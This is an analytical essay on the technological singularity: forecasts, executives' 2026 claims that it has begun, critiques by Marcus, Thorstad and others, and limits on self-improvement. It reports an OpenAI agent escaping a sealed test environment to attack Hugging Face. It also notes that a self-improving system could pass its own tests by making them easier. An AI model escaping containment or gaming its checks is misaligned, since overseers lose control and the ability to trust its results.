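Kurzweil describes a gradual process that has already begun, but he uses the word "singularity" for its later stage. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, his June 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps his earlier dates of 2029 for human-level machines and 2045 for the singularity. People leave more and more messages, photographs and videos online, and he expects these to support realistic simulations of particular people, with their memories and personalities, by the end of this decade. In the 2030s, he expects brain implants to play a part in human decisions and tiny robots to enter the brain through its capillaries.

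*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. Mediafax reports that he told *The Guardian* the increase by 2045 would be a millionfold. If both figures measure the same thing, he has cut the expected gain by a factor of a thousand without changing the date. He says the price-performance of computing roughly doubles every year, and at that rate a factor of a thousand amounts to about ten years of growth. The date evidently depends less on the calculation than his charts suggest.

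In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contrasts Altman's gradual change with Kurzweil's singularity, describing Kurzweil's as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. This description fits Vinge's singularity better, since Kurzweil draws smooth curves and makes predictions for the years beyond 2045. Kurzweil and Altman differ mainly about the date.

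### The announcements of 2026

On 4 January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, posted "We have entered the Singularity" on X (Pa Rock's Ramble blog, 2026). He also declared 2026 the year of the singularity (Electrek, 2026). In a podcast interview that LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January, Musk called the singularity a point of no return, "similar to an event horizon", and promised abundance for everyone. He made these remarks as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round.

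By 31 January, Musk was placing humanity nearer the beginning of the process. Moltbook, a new social network on which AI agents post messages to one another, was attracting a lot of attention, and he commented that it was "Just the very early stages of the singularity". Fortune (2026) reports that he added that people were using much less than a billionth of the sun's power. If he is measuring progress on that scale, almost the whole process is still to come.

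Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, used a more cautious image when he closed Google's annual developer conference on 19 May, saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand, and that he takes "singularity" to mean "the era that we're in".

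He gave a slightly different explanation at Stanford the same week, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June. He described the singularity as the era "in and around" the arrival of AGI, which he expects in about 2030, give or take a year. He chose the word because he thinks AGI will effectively begin a new human era, with perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He said so in 2026 because AI agents had started to be useful in people's work. The two explanations differ slightly on whether the era has begun, but foothills come before the mountain, so the Stanford version fits his image better.

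Altman went further on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" and then "This is the moment." In 2025 he had written that the singularity happens bit by bit, so "the moment" was a step back towards the older idea of a sudden change. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances, including this attack. In a post quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Musk gave the reason that AI is "already superhuman at many things".

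On 22 November Musk wrote, "Undeniable superintelligence has arrived. Welcome to the singularity," according to El Cronista. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Musk did not say which model he meant. He had said in January that people had already entered the singularity, but he now made the stronger claim that superintelligence had arrived, an event Good and Vinge would have recognised. This is also the easiest of these claims to dispute, because superintelligence has a fairly clear meaning.

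### What an observer inside the process would notice

People who reject these announcements often point out that life goes on much as before. The best argument for the gradual view is that people living through an accelerating process might not notice a break even if there was one.

Nick Bostrom compared entering the singularity to falling into a black hole, in remarks to Business Insider quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* Someone who falls in will at some point "glide over the hole's event horizon" and can never rejoin the rest of the universe, but to them everything still seems the same. Bostrom concluded that it may be impossible to know exactly when people have crossed into the singularity.

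The physics supports him, because whether someone has crossed an event horizon depends on whether any path still leads back out, and they may find no sign of it by looking around. *The event horizon is near*, a short post on naml.us, had already applied the image to Kurzweil. It says that a horizon looks like a singularity to a distant observer, while someone falling in always sees the horizon as further down. It adds that the difference in gravity between head and feet tears apart anyone who comes close. That is true of small black holes, but at the horizon of a very large one the difference is too slight to feel.

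Others who hold this view are more pessimistic. *The Singularity Is Not Near—It's Already Here* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) compares humanity to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up until it is too late. Altman expects people to adapt, but the columnist thinks technology is now changing faster than they can, whereas people had generations to adjust to the Industrial Revolution.

Bostrom's comparison addresses the objection that nothing feels different, but it does not show that anyone has crossed a horizon, because everything would also seem the same to people nowhere near one. Physicists can locate a black hole's horizon from its mass and rotation, but nobody has an equation that locates the horizon of AI progress, so a claim to be past it needs other evidence. Bostrom was cautious about that evidence, seeing only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He thought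 AI still lacked the ability to keep learning, and compared working with current systems to working with a brilliant, very well-educated recruit who is always on their first day at the job.

### How the newer version differs from the older one

| | Vinge in 1993 | Altman, Musk and Hassabis in 2025 and 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moment or period | A point at which old models fail | Mostly a period without a sharp beginning |
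| Future or present | Within thirty years | Under way, or just beginning |
| Unforeseeable or manageable | Beyond human prediction | For Altman, manageable for those who live through it |
| Who makes the claim | A novelist and university teacher | Heads of companies that build AI |

Vinge forecast a range of dates for superhuman intelligence, and his forecast will be wrong if 2030 passes without it. The claim that the singularity is already under way has no deadline, so readers can judge it only if the speaker says what would have to be true now. Hassabis came closest to doing that.

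The change from unforeseeable to manageable is larger, because it removes the feature that gave the singularity its name. Instapundit's *The AI singularity … then what?* relays the old view from the commentator James Pethokoukis, who says that if people can know what lies on the other side, it is not a singularity. Altman writes that most of the path ahead "is now lit", although he also finds it hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. Altman's two statements can both be true, because someone who can't guess the inventions of 2035 may still predict that people will get used to them, just as a weak chess player can't guess Deep Blue's moves but can predict that it will win. But Altman's prediction holds only if superintelligent systems do what people want. Vinge doubted that people could count on this, which is why he imagined a fast-thinking prisoner talking his way out of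 a locked house.

The speakers also have more to gain than Vinge did. A company can raise money more easily if it persuades investors that it is building the most important technology in history. Electrek lists Musk's earlier claims that Tesla cars had "a mind" (made in 2023), that AGI would arrive by 2025 (made in 2024) and, when it had not, that it would arrive in 2026. The article connects his latest claims to Tesla's falling sales. At Stanford, Hassabis complained that some of his peers were "way too certain", and he suspected that the public had noticed ulterior motives, such as raising money, behind some of the messages.

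Commercial interest doesn't show that a claim is false, and people with a commercial interest in AI don't all agree about the singularity. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the AI industry, dismissed talk of it as "made up", according to The Week. Heads of laboratories also see unreleased models and may know things that outsiders don't. The older writers weren't all disinterested either, since Kurzweil is an inventor who now works for Google. Outside the companies, Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, told The Jerusalem Post that the singularity might have been reached, because AI models can solve mathematical problems that humans can't (*Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?*, 2026). But the newspaper had defined the singularity as the point where AI produces better results than people, which is much easier to meet than any definition involving an era or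 a point of no return.

### Marcus's list of definitions

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, replied to Altman and Musk in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (Marcus). Since the executives don't define the word, he tries several definitions and argues that we have not reached the singularity under any of them.

Marcus finds no age of abundance, and points to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. Technology has not grown beyond human control, because people can still switch it off. People have not merged with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil's definition requires, and Marcus doesn't think the future has become impossible to foresee. No system meets Good's standard of far surpassing everyone at every intellectual activity. Marcus once made a bet about ten things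 that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and by his count current systems can do no more than two.

Altman could answer that Marcus tests for a finished singularity, whereas Altman claims only that one has begun. The Industrial Revolution, for example, was under way in Britain in 1800, though most people there were not factory workers. This is an adequate reply to the tests for abundance, brain implants and Good's machine, but Altman would then have to say what other signs show that a singularity has begun.

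The test of control is more difficult. Marcus calls the attack on Hugging Face a drill because a person at OpenAI started it, the company had not put its ordinary safeguards in place, and a physical firewall would have prevented it. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, also notes that the models were pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could shut them down. He thinks a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. But a point of no return doesn't have to be technical. Marcus says greed is the main reason people don't switch AI off, and Hassabis describes the competing laboratories as being in a prisoners' dilemma, in which whoever takes more time over safety falls behind. If each company could stop but none would, the process might be irreversible in practice even though every machine could still be switched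 off. Musk and Altman do not make this argument, but it is probably the best way to defend the claim about the event horizon.

In May, Stanford's president asked Hassabis to define the term and got an answer, so Marcus goes too far when he later writes that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined it and nobody else has asked. Marcus does accept that "foothills" is safer than what Altman and Musk said. He also doubts that there will be a single moment that later generations call the singularity, because intelligence has many dimensions and progress on them is uneven. Altman's 2025 essay offers much the same picture but calls it the singularity, whereas Marcus takes the lack of a single moment as a reason to doubt that a singularity will happen.

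### Frozen models, ladders and driving lessons

In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney dispute the claim that the singularity has begun. They say a singularity requires a machine that repeatedly improves itself and exceeds human intelligence. A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from what it did. To make a model smarter, people have to start another training run.

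This is accurate, and it rules out the old picture of a program that becomes self-aware and rewrites itself. It is less effective against Altman, who had already conceded that no system was updating its own code without people. He describes a loop in which a laboratory uses one model to help build the next, and each model can stay frozen. Riemer and Peter accept that models help to write code and generate training data, but reply that people start every round. That is a good reason to call the process larval, but it doesn't show that the process must stay that way.

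Their other objection is that "there is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". Human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, and people learn continuously by acting in the world. A model has neither a body nor needs, and it outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract but fails at things any child can do. They conclude that asking which is more intelligent makes no sense. If they are right, Musk's "undeniable superintelligence" is hard to defend, because it requires a comparison across nearly all intellectual tasks. Hassabis's era is less vulnerable to this objection, since AI could transform society without surpassing people on any general scale. The objection also doesn't defeat Chalmers's version of the argument, which depends only on how good machines are at creating their successors.

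Yann LeCun, a French-American pioneer of neural networks, replied to Musk's November post that he had just learned superintelligence exists, "but we still don't have level 5 self-driving". Level 5 cars could drive anywhere, in any conditions, without human help. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun added that robots still can't match what an eight-year-old can do without training, El Cronista reports.

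LeCun's example of a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours counts against Musk even if superintelligence concerns only intellectual tasks. Driving is partly a physical skill, but learning a new and dangerous task from very little practice is as much an intellectual ability as proving theorems. The example is weaker evidence against the gradual view. In his 2025 timetable, Altman wrote that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, so their absence in 2026 doesn't count against him. It does mean that the loop in which robots build more robots had not started.

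### Whether anything could show it false

Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the singularity can begin while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, anyone can treat each new AI capability as another sign that it has arrived. An uneventful year is also consistent with this view, because Altman predicts that the wonders will feel routine. The view therefore tells people very little about what to expect.

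One defence of this view compares the present to the Industrial Revolution. Someone who said in 1790 that a new industrial age had begun would have been right, although they could not have proved it by pointing to any single machine. Historians identified the period later, from what followed. The claim that the singularity has begun could likewise be meaningful and true before anyone can check it. But if later events decide the question, nobody in 2026 knows whether it has begun, and the claim is a forecast.

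Hassabis predicted that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills of the singularity, and he gave a date for AGI. If neither AGI nor anything like a new era has arrived by 2036, his prediction will have been wrong.

Altman has not committed himself in this way. He gave dates for agents, new insights and robots, but did not say that missing them would mean the takeoff hadn't started. His remark about doing ten years of research in one year would make a better test. If research in 2035 moves at about the same pace as in 2025, no takeoff had started in 2025, however good the products have become. If it moves ten times faster, he was right that the takeoff had started, though not necessarily that it would be gentle. To use this test, people would need to agree beforehand on how to measure a year's worth of research, and Altman would have to accept that a poor result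 counts against his claim.

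## The view that the idea was never sound

Marcus and LeCun deny that the singularity has arrived. Other critics reject the hypothesis itself, because they think the growth it predicts is unlikely ever to happen. The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed version of this case. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then quickly rise far above it.

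### How much growth the hypothesis needs

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that machines will improve their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until machines far more intelligent than people control humanity's future.

Two advocates, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years if intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, and about 20 years if it doubled every two years. Many advocates therefore assume growth that reaches infinity at a definite date. In Nick Bostrom's model, as Thorstad describes it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before the end of month 18, and then becomes infinite.

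Thorstad says such growth is so unusual that people should give it a low probability until someone produces very strong evidence for it, though he does not say it is physically impossible. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published 2024 version. "Undersupported" fits his arguments better, since most of them show gaps in the case for an explosion. But he still writes in the published version that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which is more than those gaps can establish.

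The strength of the evidence needed also depends on how people define a singularity. When Harris summarised the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter proposed a much lower standard, an economy that grows more than tenfold within a decade. Such growth would be astonishing, but it requires far less than a thousandfold gain in intelligence within months. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence applies most strongly to the fastest versions of the hypothesis.

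### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, because the easiest discoveries are made first and each later one takes more work. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort chip makers needed for each doubling under Moore's law rose eighteenfold.

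He expects machine researchers to face the same decline, because the remaining problems are harder whoever works on them. He allows that machines may be affected less by one cause of the decline, the growing amount that human researchers have to learn before contributing anything, because machines are good at storing large bodies of knowledge.

Another commenter on Harris's summary replied that standard models of economic growth predict runaway growth even when ideas get much harder to find. This prediction requires that AI can replace people in most useful tasks and that companies can turn extra income into more AI workers. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad never called the difficulty of finding ideas a decisive obstacle. He lists it as one of several reasons for doubt and asks for an argument strong enough to outweigh them all.

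Thorstad's own example of chips shows that ideas can get much harder to find without preventing an intelligence explosion. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed for each doubling rose only eighteenfold. If chip makers could have turned transistors into researchers in the same proportion, the supply of researchers would have grown far faster than the difficulty of the work. They couldn't because no chip of the time could do a researcher's job, but an AI laboratory may be able to. Its extra researchers would still duplicate some of each other's work and compete for equipment, so the comparison doesn't prove that an explosion would follow.

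### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process can go no faster than its slowest essential part allows. If a job takes ten hours and engineers make nine of them instant, the job still takes one hour, so it is only ten times faster. Thorstad applies this to AI self-improvement. Better AI may need new chips, which need mines, factories and a lot of electricity, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Software may have limits too, if search methods and neural networks are already close to the best possible performance.

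A commenter on Harris's summary objected that a laboratory can often get around a shortage. If it runs out of data, it can look for algorithms that need less, or use computing power to generate more. If it runs out of ideas for algorithms, it can train larger models. This is a good reply to the claim that a single obstacle is enough to stop progress, though each substitute has its own limits. Another commenter said the bottleneck argument would also rule out machines surpassing people at chess and Go, which they have done. That comparison is weaker, because a program can play millions of games of chess without building anything or waiting for a result from the outside world.

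A more recent version of the argument concerns how long experiments take. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates researchers searching for improvements among many useless ideas. An intelligent researcher is more likely to choose the best available idea, while a less intelligent one mostly picks at random. If one researcher chooses the best idea nine times in ten and another does so one time in ten, the first can be at most nine times as fast. In the simulations, the more intelligent researcher was 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast. Even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed about 900 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with about 9 when each test took one.

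The ceiling follows from Luuk's assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of experiment. Real scientists can also invent a faster test or learn more from the same result. But some delays are hard to avoid, such as the months a drug trial needs to reveal long-term effects. Luuk accepts that purely digital fields escape much of the problem because trial and error is quick there. AI research is partly digital. His argument is therefore stronger against the idea that a machine could transform medicine within weeks than against the idea that software could improve rapidly.

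Physical limits are a separate obstacle. Thorstad points out that packing more transistors onto a chip makes the chip harder to keep cool, that new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Any process of improvement will eventually meet limits like these. But a limit far above human intelligence would leave room for an intelligence explosion that ends in a plateau. To rule out an explosion, a critic would have to show that the limit is close to the human level. In his 2016 paper, Walsh saw no reason to think that people are near the limit, and little reason to think the limit is far above them.

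### Computing power and intelligence

Thorstad next argues that computer hardware has improved much faster than computers' performance at difficult tasks. He cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially, but performance rose only linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would believe. Exponential growth in intelligence might therefore require computing power to grow even faster than exponentially.

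The result depends on the scale, however. Ratings in chess and Go are logarithmic. In the usual system, a player who leads by 400 points has an expected score ten times the opponent's. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially. Walsh noted more generally that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

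This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it doesn't help his opponents much. If the shape of the curve depends on the scale, they can't claim an explosion until they choose a scale. Thorstad invites them to name a measure of intelligence that shows sustained exponential growth. They would then have to explain why a machine that scores a thousand times higher on that measure should have extraordinary powers.

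Thorstad's figures are also about how well a single system performs, so they provide little evidence for or against Ord's "labour explosion", in which a laboratory gets more artificial researchers without making any of them cleverer.

### The arguments for an explosion

Thorstad also examines his opponents' arguments. Chalmers's argument requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. To support this, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person, and suggests that a relatively small difference in ability enabled Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

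Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it does not show whether the same relation would hold after many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such a machine, so greater intelligence does not always bring a greater ability to design machines.

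Bostrom's argument is more detailed. In his model, the speed of improvement equals the effort put into designing a system divided by "recalcitrance", or how strongly the problem resists that effort. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. To make growth reach infinity, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He bases this on the history of computing, where he supposes that roughly constant effort kept doubling the machines' capacity.

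Doubling hardware capacity took far more research in 2014 than in 1971, so the effort was not constant and recalcitrance was increasing. This is Thorstad's most effective criticism because it removes the evidence for Bostrom's central assumption. It doesn't refute every model of an explosion, though. The model that Ord takes from Charles Jones already assumes that ideas get harder to find, and growth in it still reaches infinity under some conditions.

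### Walsh's objections before GPT

Walsh raised several of these doubts before GPT-style models existed. Like McDermott, he warned that an AI system could improve itself forever and still gain little if its improvements shrink quickly enough. He also agreed with Vinge that speed alone is not enough.

Walsh also objected that human intelligence has no special position on the scale from cockroach to mouse to human. Advocates often assume that progress will take off once machines pass the human level, but they don't explain why it should happen there. People may not be intelligent enough to build a machine that could start the process. He allowed that a tipping point might exist at another level.

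He added that even a superhuman machine couldn't solve some mathematical problems. No computer can solve a problem that is provably undecidable, and for others the work grows so quickly with the problem's size that exponentially better computers don't keep up. These limits are real, but they apply to people too, so a machine could far surpass human ability without overcoming them.

Walsh argued that doing a task well is different from getting better at learning, and he considered this one of his strongest objections. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and objects, but this had not helped anyone design a better neural network. People also find it easier to learn a particular skill than to improve their general ability to learn.

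GPT-style models have weakened this objection. Much of AI research is programming, so a model that gets better at programming also becomes more useful for building its successor. Speech recognisers could not help in this way. But writing code for an experiment is still much easier than discovering a better way to learn, so Walsh's distinction remains important for the hardest part of the research.

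Even if all of Walsh's objections are correct, superhuman AI could still arrive. He expected it within thirty or forty years and thought we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves". Although he rejected runaway growth, he was predicting a singularity by Vinge's definition, which requires only greater-than-human intelligence.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Riemer and Peter's objection that humans and machines can't be placed on a single scale of intelligence also applies to arguments about growth. If intelligence is a collection of different abilities, no single number can measure it, so it makes little sense to ask how fast that number grows. Thorstad accepts that such doubts have some force. He sets them aside because many AI researchers speak of general intelligence, and he wants an argument that works even if they are right to do so.

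Luuk distinguishes intelligence from knowledge and control, which people often confuse with it. He defines intelligence as skill at choosing hypotheses that turn out to be correct, compared between systems with the same knowledge and computing budget. Knowledge is what a system can already look up, and control is what it can do. A model that performs better because its developers gave it more documents has gained knowledge but may be no more intelligent by this definition. The distinction matters for claims about self-improvement because a system can gain a great deal from its first large library and much less from the second.

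Advocates can answer this objection by dropping general intelligence from the argument. Chalmers's alternative argument requires only one ability that helps systems produce successors with more of the same ability, and Thorstad acknowledges that the hypothesis might hold in this form. This version would not support every claim about superintelligence, since a machine could become extremely good at designing AI while remaining poor at other work. The ability would still have to grow quickly over many generations, so Thorstad's doubts about growth would also apply to this version.

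### Models trained on their own output

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) shows mathematically that training a language model on text written by its predecessor has no built-in tendency to produce a better model. Such training seems an easy way to start Good's process because a model can write enormous amounts of text.

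Let Q stand for the probabilities that the current model gives to different pieces of text, and R for those of its successor. If engineers train the successor only to imitate the current model, its average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term measures how unpredictable the current model's text is, and the successor can't change it. The second measures how much the successor differs from the current model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. If the current model answers a certain kind of question correctly 60 percent of the time, an exact copy will too.

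The proof assumes perfect training, unlimited text and imitation as the only goal. With limited text, the successor can be worse than its predecessor. In a simple case where each new model reproduces the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the previous one, every round removes on average 1/N of the remaining variety. With samples of 100, about 37 percent of the original variety is left after a hundred rounds. Researchers call this kind of decline "model collapse".

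Outside data can keep a model trained on its own output from degrading. Suppose it makes up half of the training data in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. Its share shrinks towards zero, but the model's errors still disappear in the long run. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth, and so on, half of the original error remains permanently. The total of the shares across all rounds therefore matters more than the share in any one round. Zenil and colleagues use this result to correct an earlier claim that the share must stay above some minimum.

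They also tested the idea with 48 simple hidden rules, each of which generated a sequence of zeros and ones. A program received the first eight digits and had 14 rounds to find the rule. When it added its own predictions to the evidence, it ended with 54 percent accuracy on later digits, little better than guessing, and found only 2 percent of the rules. When it received one correct digit per round, its accuracy rose to 99 percent. When it could choose which digit to receive, it found every rule. In all three versions, the program's current rule fit all the evidence it had accepted, so the fit didn't show whether it was getting closer to the true rule. The experiment illustrates the argument well but is not a strong independent test, since only the second and third versions gave the program new information.

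### What the proof leaves open

Web Directions says a blog post presented an earlier version of this work as proof that AI cannot improve itself. Zenil and colleagues make a much narrower claim. A chess program can learn from games against itself because the rules determine who wins. A model can learn from its own mathematical proofs if a separate program checks them, or from its own code if it runs the code and measures the result. People don't have to supply the check, so a system could design its own experiments and learn from them with very little human help.

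Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* says that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, meaning that models can keep improving themselves and producing further models. The proof concerns a loop that is closed in a different sense, because it receives no outside evidence. A laboratory could remove human workers from its loop and still supply it with measurements and experimental results.

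Zenil and colleagues think that open-ended improvement also requires "symbolic model synthesis". A system would have to build explicit explanations, such as programs or equations, work out what follows from them and test the results. Any neural network that can do this counts. They also say that the developers of Fable and Astra, two leading model families of 2026, already use such methods. By their own account, the proof about pure imitation doesn't apply to the systems most likely to start an intelligence explosion.

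They do identify a harder problem, which is that a system could seem to improve by making its own tests easier to pass. The rules of chess stay the same while a program improves, but an intelligence explosion would involve new fields and goals, so the system might have to revise its tests. Using a similar model as the judge may not help, since the two may share weaknesses. Zenil and colleagues found some sign of this in an exploratory analysis of 26 versions of existing language models, where models from the same family tended to deviate from the expected predictions in similar ways.

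AI laboratories can avoid the problem in some of their work. For example, they can measure whether a new training method uses less computing power without relying on the model's opinion of it. They have a harder time checking whether a model has become better at choosing research questions, because the results may take years to appear.

### An explosion that nobody has observed

A simpler objection is that people have discussed self-improving machines for decades without ever seeing an intelligence explosion. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a preprint dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi claims that no AI system had ever shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". He says that the gains in experiments were modest and levelled off after one or two rounds, and that human researchers made every major advance in AI model design between 2023 and 2025.

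Later work supports El Louadi's main claim but makes the rest look dated. Wen's 2026 review also found no reliable speed-up, and nobody has yet shown the open-ended, fully autonomous process that El Louadi describes. But AISI describes AI systems that propose and test some of their own research ideas, so people no longer control every step as completely as he suggests.

His two charts are weaker evidence than they appear. The first shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration. He calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using a known formula for how models improve with more of it. Because the formula assumes smooth improvement, the line would not show a sudden acceleration even if one had happened.

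The second chart compares rising research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum. El Louadi is right that much of the laboratories' progress came from using more chips and data, but the chart doesn't show how much harder further progress had become.

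The absence of an explosion so far is also weak evidence about the future if an explosion requires AI systems that can do most of a researcher's work. No machine came close to that for most of the sixty years since Good's paper. The objection will become much stronger if laboratories automate their research and progress still doesn't accelerate.

### The charge of religion and ideology

Other critics criticize the people who believe in the singularity. Fisher and Severini divide the debate about AI into two camps. "Transformationalists" believe that AGI is coming and will change society profoundly. "Skeptics", a more varied group, doubt that AI can or will meet those expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil consider the change inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom consider it likely if technological development continues and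 superintelligence is possible.

Fisher and Severini argue that the two camps disagree less about the technology than about history. The camps dispute whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and what path technological change follows. As an early example of singularity thinking, Fisher and Severini describe the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

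Adams shows that people could expect a singularity without any evidence about intelligent machines. But some of the disagreement between the camps is about evidence rather than outlook. Thorstad's argument about the path of technological change relies on figures for drugs and chips, and better figures could strengthen or weaken it.

According to Fisher and Severini, the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that techno-optimism and the kind of transhumanism it supports rest less on science than on a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. Transhumanism is the project of using technology to take people beyond their present biological limits. El Louadi argues that fear of superintelligence distracts the public from the growing power of a few companies that control data and computing.

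These accusations don't show whether machines can set off an intelligence explosion, since that doesn't depend on its advocates' politics, though they may be good reasons to distrust a movement or oppose its political aims. People on the other side make similar accusations. The investor Marc Andreessen has called people who fear AI naive ideologues or opportunists who want regulation to protect their companies. Walsh, who rejects the singularity, regretted that its association with life extension and transhumanism had distracted people from the question of whether machines could improve themselves quickly enough to cause it.

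Criticism of believers does matter when someone accepts a forecast mainly because experts made it, since a shared ideology among those experts is a reason to trust the forecast less. It also matters when an argument depends on a belief about the purpose of history. Kurzweil accepts that every technology eventually stops improving quickly, but he expects a new one to take over each time, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. He traces this pattern back to the beginning of the universe and sees a purpose in it. If history has no such purpose, he needs another reason to expect that the next technology will always arrive in time. Good's argument avoids this problem because it relies only on what machines could do to improve their successors.

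## Whether interest in the singularity has faded

People often claim that interest in the singularity faded once GPT-style models arrived. Arguments about whether the idea is sound don't show whether this is true, because people's interest in an idea doesn't always match its merit.

Fading interest could mean that people use the word "singularity" less, or pay less attention to machines far beyond human ability, whatever they call them. It could also mean that they put less organised effort into the subject through conferences, institutes and donations. One of these can fall while another rises. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000, dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013 but kept its mission of ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

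### Figures on the word

Interest in the singularity is hard to measure by counting uses of the word "singularity", because mathematicians and physicists often use it in other senses. A search for only "technological singularity" excludes most of those uses but misses people who just say "the singularity", as Altman and Musk do.

Google Books can count how often a phrase appears in scanned books each year, and Google Trends tracks searches from 2004 onwards. Either could compare "technological singularity" with "AGI" and "superintelligence". Published figures for that comparison are hard to find, which is not evidence that interest has risen or fallen.

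Such a chart would also be easy to misread. *Super-forecasting the 'technological singularity' risks from artificial intelligence* (Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues, 2022) used Google Trends to compare worldwide searches for AI, cybersecurity and cyber risk from 2004 to 2021, but did not include searches for the singularity. Google gives the highest point on a chart a score of 100 and scales everything else to it. In February 2021 cybersecurity scored 73, AI 61 and cyber risk 3. The 3 means that people searched for cyber risk far less than for the other two, not that they were losing interest in it. "Technological singularity" would probably look just as flat beside "AI", even if searches for it were doubling.

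Commercial estimates suggest that searches for a related phrase, "AI singularity", have grown. In September 2025 Exploding Topics' *Ai singularity* reported a search volume of 9,900 and growth of 614 percent. In November Exploding Topics reported the same volume but growth of more than 99 times. Taken literally, the first growth figure implies a starting volume of about 1,400 and the second about 100 or less. The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different periods, which the site does not state. Some of the growth may also come from people who would once have typed "technological singularity". The figures are too vague to show how much interest grew or when.

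Wikipedia publishes exact page views, but Pew Research Center (2026) starts its page-view figures in 2015 because of changes in the counting method and gaps in the data. A similar series would start too late to show what happened when the Singularity Institute changed its name. Some counts are also unreliable. Pew leaves out the article on Cleopatra, for example, because researchers consider its views inflated.

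The available Wikipedia figures show more attention to AI in general. ChatGPT was the most-read article on English Wikipedia in 2023, when the site had more than 84 billion views, according to Fortune (2023). Poleg, in *AI Ate the Future*, tracks a fixed list of twenty articles on future-facing topics and finds that the article on artificial intelligence received 28.4 percent of their combined views in 2019 and 41.0 percent in 2025. The other nineteen articles lost share, but the same change would occur if their views stayed constant and the AI article's views rose by 75 percent. An article on the singularity could therefore lose share without losing readers.

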